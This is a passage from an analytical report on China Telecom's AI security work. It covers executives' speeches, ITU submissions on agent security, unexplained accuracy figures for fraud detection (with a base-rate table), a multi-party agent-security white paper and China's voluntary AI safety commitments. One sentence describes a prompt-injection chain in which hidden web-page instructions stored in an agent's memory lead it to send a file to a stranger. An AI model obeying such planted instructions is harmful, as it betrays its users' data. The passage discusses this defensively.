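He also promised to use "AI对抗AI" (AI against AI), meaning that the company's systems would find and handle threats on their own. Faster attacks give operators a reason to want this. GSMA's *CEO Briefing* (2026) warned them that the newest models find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Its example was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic shared for defensive work with twelve American technology partners, so a Chinese operator has to find its defences elsewhere. According to CAICT, security staff also get too many alerts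 to check by hand, and many are false. In Fujian, China Mobile has tried to fix this by combining general models such as DeepSeek with small ones trained to detect attacks.

The difficult decision is how much the system may do without human approval. A false alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken automatic block could cut off a hospital. Ke did not say when a person would step in.

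The model for this work is Jianwei (见微), named after a saying about reading small signs to see what is coming. Ke gave no test results, but said the company would make it one of the best in the industry and improve a dataset called Qianmo (阡陌) alongside it.

Nearly all of this concerns security rather than safety. Ke used the slogans "AI for 安全" and "安全 for AI", which refer to using AI for protection and protecting AI itself. Neither clearly covers a model that misbehaves without an attacker. He came closer to addressing safety when he said China Telecom would work with the industry to assess and respond to the risks of using AI, but he did not name any.

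Ke's last promise on security, to help write governance frameworks and rules, is the easiest to check. In May 2026, China Telecom submitted its *1st Revised text for XSTR.sem-AIA*, on how to evaluate the security of AI agents, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecom standards. In August, it submitted a joint draft with the network equipment maker ZTE, *Proposal of 1st revised baseline text for X.aaia-sec*, which covers a security framework for autonomous agents.

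China Telecom's cybersecurity subsidiary is one of many organisations credited on China's safety standard for generative AI, whose main drafters were Yao, Hao and colleagues. Two China Telecom employees also contributed to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) that calls for a global system centred on the United Nations. The two employees were not in the writing group, so the report is weak evidence of the company's position.

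### Liu Guiqing's figures for fraud detection

A year before Ke's speech, on 9 July 2025, Liu Guiqing spoke for China Telecom at AI for Good, an ITU summit in Switzerland. He was the group's general manager, according to a conference report two months earlier in the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2025), *数智国云 共谱新篇*, though the transcript in Digital Watch's *Embracing AI for Good* (2025) introduces him as an "operating officer".

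Liu proposed that countries and companies agree on standards for AI infrastructure, strengthen the governance of AI safety and cooperate more closely as an industry. On safety, he wanted developers to prevent risks at the source and improve risk testing throughout a system's life. The survey Li signed makes similar recommendations, but Liu did not say who should do the testing.

Earlier in the talk, he said that China Telecom's technology detects deepfake videos with over 90 percent accuracy and identifies scam calls with over 80 percent. He did not describe the test set or give a false alarm rate, and the figures mean very little without them. He spoke in Chinese and the transcript is in English, so the meaning of "accuracy" is also uncertain. It could be the share of all calls that the system classifies correctly, or only the share of scams that it catches.

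The difference is large when scams are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a scam. A filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time but catch no scams. A better filter that caught 80 percent of scams would find 800 of the 1,000 in a million calls, and its usefulness would depend on how often it flagged ordinary calls by mistake.

| Ordinary calls flagged by mistake | False alarms per million calls | Scams caught | Share of flagged calls that are scams |
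|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,800 | 800 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 800 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 800 | 44% |

The first row shows what "80 percent accuracy" would mean if the filter recognised scams and ordinary calls equally well. Hardly anyone would keep heeding its warnings. Even in the last row, more than half of the flagged calls are ordinary. That may be acceptable if the phone only displays a caution, but not if the operator cuts off the call.

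The deepfake figure has the same problem, and it also depends on which fakes the engineers tried. CAICT credits a detector from Ant Group's technology arm with over 98 percent on several test sets. That doesn't mean it's better than China Telecom's, since either company could have chosen easier videos. Detectors also generalise badly to new generators, so a figure from July 2025 is weak evidence of how well the technology works now.

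### The white paper on agents

In September 2025, China Telecom and its partners published a white paper on AI agent security. The partners included Huawei, Ant Group, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Another partner summarised it in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025).

The paper sorts the risks by what an agent is doing: perceiving its surroundings, planning, learning and remembering, or carrying out a task. This is sensible because an attack can enter at one stage and do its damage at another. For instance, an agent might read a web page with hidden instructions, store them in its memory, and act on them a week later by sending a file to a stranger. A check on the final action could stop this even if the earlier checks had failed.

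The white paper also divides responsibility among the layers of a system and the parties that run them. This would matter to an operator, since it may own the data centre, the network and the model while a customer decides what the agent does. The paper offers 33 voluntary measures and recommendations, along with cases from China Telecom and its partners.

On 1 July, probably in 2026, after the white paper appeared, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued official guidelines for choosing, running and retiring agents, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* by USITO, a trade body for American technology companies. It is not known whether the committee used the white paper.

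### The safety commitments, and whether China Telecom signed

The China AI safety commitments framework is broader. CAICT and several partners released it at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to put someone in charge of safety, test models with mock attacks before release, protect training and customer data, secure their infrastructure, disclose their models' limits, study frontier risks and cooperate internationally. The full text is in CAICT's announcement.

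Each company sets its own baseline for acceptable risk, so it has a lot of discretion. The framework builds on an earlier version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares that version with the commitments that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul text focuses on red lines, meaning levels of risk that a company must not cross, and on what the company will do if it reaches one. The 2024 Chinese text had no equivalent, and the 2025 revision did not add one.

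The revision also dropped the signatories' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the wording closest to loss of control. The 2025 text refers instead to the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. Concordia AI noticed that the new text no longer mentions agents and robots and does not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent.

China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co., apparently the subsidiary that He Zhongjiang runs, was among the first 17 signatories of the 2024 commitments. Neither the parent group nor TeleAI is on the list, whereas China Mobile signed as a group. It is unclear whether the subsidiary is also committed to the 2025 framework, because CAICT's announcement doesn't list the signatories. Concordia AI treats the original 17 as still committed and counts five newcomers, none of them from China Telecom. But AI Frontiers'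 *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was absent from the second round, so an earlier signature may not carry over.

Little has been done so far to check companies' disclosures. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing, and the alliance published 43 examples on a website. Concordia AI found the examples "relatively generic", with little detail about any one company. CAICT promised more disclosure and testing, but in its January 2026 report it still described testing whether the disclosures were true as future work.

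### Should operators have this role?

The best argument for giving operators a role is that they can see and do things other companies can't. A scam call has to cross an operator's network, for example, and the operator can warn the person who answers. China Unicom, another state-owned operator, already uses a model to detect fraud in text messages and alert recipients, according to a company speaker in a session reported by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. The speaker said staff do not read the messages. That protects customers from prying employees, but a system that can scan every message for fraud could also scan for other things, and customers have to rely on the company's account of what it looks for.

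China Telecom also has more than 900 data centres with nearly 8 gigawatts of electrical capacity, according to Ke, and Liu mentioned 6,000 smaller sites near users. In principle, a company that rents out computing power could refuse a dangerous customer or shut down an agent that was out of control. China Telecom also influences how other companies use AI. In 2025 it had over 20,000 business customers for its industry models and agents and was working with more than 30 other central state-owned enterprises, according to Ma (2025), in *China Telecom unveils major AI strategy*. If it required safety tests, this would affect a large part of the state economy.

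Singer argues that close ties between government and industry give voluntary promises more weight in China than elsewhere. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the alliance behind the commitments. The alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A state-owned operator would find it especially hard to ignore a promise that the state wanted it to keep.

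But AI Frontiers judges that China puts the safety of the most advanced models second to development and growth. A company that answers to the state will probably do the same unless the state tells it otherwise.

China Telecom also has a clear conflict of interest. Ke told the forum that the company's whole intelligent cloud is a system for selling tokens, and an agent that stops to ask permission may use fewer of them. The company launched TeleAgent between its two submissions to the ITU on agent security, so it is helping to write tests that its own product may one day have to pass. It also sells security services to customers who need to comply. This is normal in standards work, where companies often know the technology best. Huawei, Baidu and the security company 360 co-wrote China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), and AI developers such as MiniMax are on the list for the generative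 AI standard. But rules that all these sellers like may still not be strict enough.

Outsiders would struggle to tell. The ITU restricts the August draft to registered users. The network that hosted the launch of the 2025 commitments had no staff or budget of its own that year, according to AI Frontiers. CAICT runs public safety tests, but Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* that their scope had shrunk. The first round, in April 2024, included tests of whether models seek power, while an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. CAICT has since announced a wider framework that includes frontier risks.

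Scrutiny is weak outside China too. AI Frontiers describes compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide, though it adds that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

The case for relying on operators is therefore much stronger in fighting fraud and defending networks, where they have information nobody else has, than in judging the safety of their own models and agents. The survey Li signed recommends independent audits of high-risk systems, but neither Ke nor Liu offered to let outside auditors examine such systems at China Telecom.
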